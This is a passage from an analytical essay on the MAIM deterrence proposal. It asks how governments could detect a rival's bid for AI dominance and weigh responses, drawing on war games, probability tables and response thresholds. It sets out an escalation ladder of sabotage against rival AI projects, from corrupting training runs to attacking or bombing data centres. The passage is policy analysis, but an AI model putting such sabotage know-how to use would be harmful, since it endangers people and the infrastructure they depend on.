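An agreement could still give analysts better signs than they have now, because it would change how innocent states behave. Companies routinely train large models in secret today, so discovering a secret run would hardly raise the probability of a bid. After an agreement to declare all large training runs, secret training might accompany 60 per cent of bids and 3 per cent of innocent cases. Discovering a secret run would then raise the probability of a bid from 2 to 29 per cent. A frightened government might also break the agreement, so the discovery would not distinguish a crash programme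 from a bid for dominance.

An offer to stop if rivals verifiably stopped too would be better evidence of a crash programme, as long as inspections could catch a government bidding for dominance. Under weaker inspections, such a government could sign an agreement as readily as any other.

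## How sure should a government be before it acts on a warning?

Until governments can verify one another's AI work, they will have to respond to warnings they cannot confirm. The best-known proposal for doing so is MAIM, in which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states would behave this way anyway, because no great power would let a rival gain the means to subdue it. They want governments to make the threat clearer and more predictable, so that it prevents bids without starting a war by mistake.

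### How MAIM depends on warning

The name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state would disrupt its rival's project before the rival finished it, rather than wait to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

A government would begin by spying. If it found a dangerous project, it might secretly corrupt the training of a model, then openly attack the data centre's computers, then bomb the building or its power supply. Beyond that, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Starting small would give the rival several chances to back down. The proposal also calls for data centres to be in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people.

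For this to work, governments must recognise a bid for dominance early enough to stop it, and they must leave ordinary data centres alone. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to develop ways of telling the two apart, including inspections, so that nobody sabotages a data centre that only serves consumers.

Mistakes would also make the threat of sabotage a weaker deterrent. Suppose sabotage would hit 70 per cent of bids but also 60 per cent of innocent projects. A government that made a bid would raise its risk of sabotage by only 10 percentage points, and might decide that the added risk was too small to matter.

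### Could a rival see a bid in time?

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments can reliably track a rival's progress in AI. He argues that chips and data centres are the easiest things to watch but poor measures of progress, because a laboratory can also get ahead through better algorithms or more efficient training. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 for this reason. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for spies to follow, and the work is spread over many laboratories, at least a dozen in the United States alone. The spying could itself cause a conflict, since an agent who can measure a rival's progress can probably steal its methods too.

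Arnold imagines American analysts watching China stockpile advanced chips. They conclude that China is racing to build superintelligence, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud service. The United States sabotages the project, and China retaliates. The analysts could have tested their conclusion by waiting, because a cloud service should start signing up customers within months. Arnold worries that a government that thought its survival was at stake would not wait that long.

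Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could lead to war, but reply that any race to superintelligence would have this danger, with or without MAIM. That seems right, but MAIM would also change what governments do with poor information. They hope states will come to regard sabotage of a bid as legitimate self-defence. If states did, a victim might be less likely to answer sabotage with war, but a government would also have fewer reasons to hesitate before acting on a mistaken warning. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

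### Where is the red line?

MAIM's defenders say that a state would cross a red line if it used a huge fleet of AIs to develop the next generation of AI without human help. David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) argues that this line is too blurred and comes too late. AI takes over research gradually, so a state could move towards full automation in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. It could even get there without aiming to, because a model that gets better at programming will usually get better at building AI. Even developers cannot predict exactly what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government would know less than they do. Developers can also improve a model after training by giving it better tools.

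Anthropic's figures for 2026 support both sides of this dispute. The share of the company's research that Claude led passed 10 per cent at some point between February and August. If Beijing had drawn a line there, it would have learned of the crossing only because Anthropic chose to publish its estimates. But people still took part in all of the work, so Anthropic had not reached full automation, the line that MAIM's defenders propose. That line is clearer than one drawn at partial automation, but a state that waits for it has less time to respond.

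People also disagree about how much less time there would be to react. Abecassis cites people who think that automated research could produce a decisive result too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections say this would take months to years. Even months might be uncomfortably short. If automation made research ten times as fast and a rival took three months to confirm its suspicions, the leader would meanwhile make as much progress as it used to make in two and a half years.

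Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that red lines don't have to be precise. American generals have said that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and nobody has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid. Delaney gives a similar example in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but the uncertainty still makes it more careful.

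Vague threats work in these cases because the other side knows how to avoid anything that might trigger them, since ordinary business doesn't involve attacking a foreign power grid. But an AI company moves towards automated research whenever it improves its product, so a vague threat would either deter much ordinary progress or lose credibility as companies ignored it.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that if talks fail to clarify the line, small acts of sabotage would show the rival that it had gone too far. They also say that MAIM does not depend on the victim knowing who was responsible. Both claims can be true, but not of the same act. A rival that thinks its cooling system failed by accident won't learn that it crossed a line. An open attack would make that clear, but if the analysts were wrong, the people attacked were running a cloud service and would have no idea what to stop doing.

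Abecassis finds the plan for inspections circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspectors, but without inspectors a state may not know when to carry out the threat. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can see more easily. Every big cloud company would cross that line, so it would no longer help distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary progress. The line would limit both, and Abecassis accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of AI.

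### Would the threat work?

Sabotage may only slow down a determined state. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. An AI developer whose training run goes wrong can return to a saved copy of the model. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but neither ever stopped the other.

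Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND wrote an essay, which Mazarr summarises in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. They also doubt that intelligence would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Each side would watch the other with something close to paranoia, which could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

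Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are more fragile than this suggests. The largest data centres are hard to hide or bury, security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. Delaney adds that a saboteur might only have to claim to have hidden malicious code in a model, since the owner might then be afraid to use the model for military work.

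The RAND essay also questions whether a bidder would have any reason to stop. A bidder that stops loses its programme, and sabotage would take nothing more. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still make a bidder spend money on protection, and might push it towards less dangerous research methods. This is a reasonable defence of a more modest policy, but a government that expected to be subjugated would want more.

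The saboteur also has to worry about retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that American policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, particularly if they were unsure what superintelligence could do. Governments now treat training an AI model as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous, and they would need to be very confident of the danger to reverse those judgments.

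Delaney later put numbers on the argument:

- a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence
- a 60 per cent chance that, if so, China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack
- a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down

Multiplying these probabilities gives a 25 per cent chance that events would follow MAIM's logic. They also imply a 17 per cent chance that China would do serious damage and the United States would refuse to back down, the outcome most likely to end in war. The probabilities are one researcher's guesses, but someone who finds them roughly right should be nervous about relying on the threat.

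*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the AI race as a series of games. In the model, states tend to end up sabotaging each other, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the situation less stable. States have more reason to cooperate when the model includes shared dangers, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it.

### The Two Moonshots exercise

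RAND has tested how people might respond to such a warning. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which participants advised an imaginary American president. The intelligence agencies first told them that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Later they learned that a leading American company wanted direct government support because it had passed a performance threshold that it said amounted to AGI.

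Participants had to judge whether either claim was technically plausible, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly. Their advice depended heavily on what they thought AGI would do. Those who expected it to give the first country to build it a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures, and were more willing to consider steps that might make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried most about AI safety were more willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

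Six runs of one scenario cannot predict what a real president would do, and Girven, also of RAND, says these exercises are for preparedness, not prediction. But the participants had a much better warning than most analysts could hope for, one that included a decision, a budget and a deadline, and they still disagreed about what to do. More evidence about China's plans would not have settled their argument about what AGI can do. According to *Against racing to AGI*, the belief that the first to build it wins everything also gives states a motive for preventive war.

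The warning did not cover what China wanted AGI for. A frightened government might well set a 12-month deadline. The budget would be weak evidence by now, since a few American companies plan to spend more than three times as much in a single year.

Many participants wanted to invest in American AI, relax energy regulations and give laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. If the United States did this in response to a false alarm, Beijing would see a government suddenly giving its AI companies money and secrets, and could take that as strong evidence of a bid for dominance.

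### Matching the response to the warning

A government does not have to choose between sabotage and doing nothing. It can compare responses by how probable a bid would have to be to justify each of them. The threshold used earlier assumed that acting costs nothing extra if the bid is real. That is a poor assumption for an attack, because a war is just as destructive when the warning is true. Let C be what a response costs whether or not there is a bid, M the harm that a successful bid would do, and s the share of that harm that the response would prevent. The response is worthwhile if the probability of a bid, p, is high enough:

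p > C / (s × M)

The table sets M at 1,000. All the other costs and effects are invented too.

| Response | Cost | Share of harm prevented | Probability of a bid needed | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect more intelligence | 0.5 | 5% | 1% | Yes |
| Ask the rival directly | 1 | 5% | 2% | No, the rival may learn what gave it away |
| Temporary defensive measures | 5 | 20% | 2.5% | Yes |
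| Lasting resilience | 10 | 40% | 2.5% | Partly, and useful without a bid |
| Sanctions | 20 | 10% | 20% | Mostly |
| Covert sabotage | 100 | 30% | 33% | No |
| Open attack on data centres | 400 | 50% | 80% | No |

The costs differ by a factor of 800 and the effects by only a factor of ten, so fairly large errors would not change the order much. The exact thresholds are less reliable. For example, if the cost of an attack were above 500, the threshold would exceed 100 per cent, and a government should not attack even if it were certain of a bid.

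In the earlier example of a rival that announces a national project to build superintelligence, the probability was 11 per cent for a bid and 70 per cent for a crash programme. At those probabilities, a government should take every action in the first four rows and none in the last three. It should probably start by asking, because a frightened rival might welcome an offer to stop together, while sanctions or sabotage would confirm its fears.

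Asking may also teach the rival what to hide, as it taught India in 1995. A government can reduce this risk by asking about something its rival knows is public, such as a new data centre, without revealing what its spies have found.

Temporary defensive measures include sending more missile submarines to sea, dispersing mobile launchers and disconnecting important networks. A government can reverse them within weeks if the warning proves false, so it can act on weak evidence. The rival may still mistake them for preparations to attack, as some Soviet commanders apparently did with NATO's exercise in 1983. Explaining the measures in advance would reduce this risk, as would avoiding any that also make a first strike easier.

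A government needs to be more certain before imposing sanctions than their modest cost suggests, because sanctions work slowly and a state close to success might ignore them. The United States restricts chip sales to China without being sure that China is making a bid for dominance, but it has other reasons.

Stealing a rival's model falls somewhere between spying and sabotage. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, one of MAIM's defenders counts theft as sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft would not harm an innocent company's customers, so a government might need less certainty to steal a model than to destroy a data centre. But a victim who discovered the theft could easily take it for the thief's own bid for dominance.

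### Riding out the danger

Cold War nuclear planners distinguished between launching missiles as soon as radar showed an attack and riding the attack out, which meant absorbing it and then retaliating. A country that could ride out an attack did not have to trust its radar. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defences against whatever weapons a rival's AI might produce. The strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it down.

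Resilience is a good response to a weak warning because most of it is useful even if nobody is making a bid for dominance. Better protection for power grids and computer networks also helps against criminals, accidents and ordinary wars. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that a resilient country could lose the sprint to advanced AI and still pull ahead later.

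Mazarr proposes a related strategy called Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China would also promise not to attack each other's AI. The United States would keep up with its rivals' technology and gather as much intelligence about their progress as it could. Mazarr also suggests hiding, dispersing and hardening AI systems so that a first strike couldn't destroy them, but if both countries did so, each would find it harder to gather intelligence on the other. MAIM's defenders would also see some of that hardening as preparation for a bid.

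Both strategies assume that a country that falls behind will have time to recover. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and unevenly across different fields, with years between a discovery and its military use. Such a delay is plausible for weapons that have to be built and tested, but less so for cyberattacks, and AI's rapid progress in 2026 has made the prospect of gradual change less reassuring. If a single leap gave one state the power to disarm all the others, resilience might only delay the result. A government that thinks such a leap is likely will therefore find it hard to rely on resilience alone, even if its evidence of a bid is weak.

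### What does waiting cost?

A government that waits may learn whether a warning is true, but it may also lose its chance to act. Suppose it is considering the covert sabotage in the table, and that in three months it will know for certain whether there is a bid. If there is none, it will do nothing. The table shows the expected harm from each choice, including any harm the sabotage itself would do.

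| Choice | 20% chance of a bid | 60% chance of a bid |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 200 | 600 |
| Sabotage at once | 240 | 520 |
| Wait, if sabotage would still work as well | 160 | 480 |
| Wait, if sabotage would work half as well | 190 | 570 |

With a 20 per cent chance of a bid, waiting is the best choice even if it halves the effect of the sabotage. With a 60 per cent chance, waiting is best only if the delay does little harm. These figures somewhat overstate the case for waiting, because three months of spying would rarely produce certainty. But a government can prepare sabotage while it waits, which reduces the harm from delay.

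Fear that the other side will act first could upset this calculation. Arnold describes a spiral in which each country expects the other to attack as soon as it suspects a breakthrough, and so feels pressure to attack first. Kreps argues that the long, ambiguous period before AGI makes miscalculation more likely, which would give such a spiral more time to start. A country that could survive sabotage and restore its AI systems would feel less pressure to attack first, so resilience also makes it safer to wait.

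### Correct warnings that look false

If a government acts on a correct warning and the rival gives up, no bid appears, and critics can say there was never going to be one. The American warning about India in 1995 might have looked like a false alarm if India had not tested its weapons three years later. MAIM would have this problem permanently. If nobody made a bid for 20 years, its supporters would credit the threat of sabotage, and its opponents would say nobody had wanted to try.

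Acting on a doubtful warning can also make it look correct. In June 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor because it feared Iraq would use the reactor to make nuclear weapons. Iraq then put far more effort into a secret weapons programme. That programme seemed to justify the Israeli warning, but several historians think the bombing did much to cause it. Likewise, if a rival sabotaged a state's data centres, that state might start a bid for dominance it had not planned.

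Here too, analysts would benefit from writing down in advance what they would expect to see in each case. A rival that abandoned a real bid would probably cancel unusual weapons orders, move researchers to other work and give chips back to customers. A rival that had never started one would have nothing to abandon, so in Arnold's example the Chinese cloud service would open for business.
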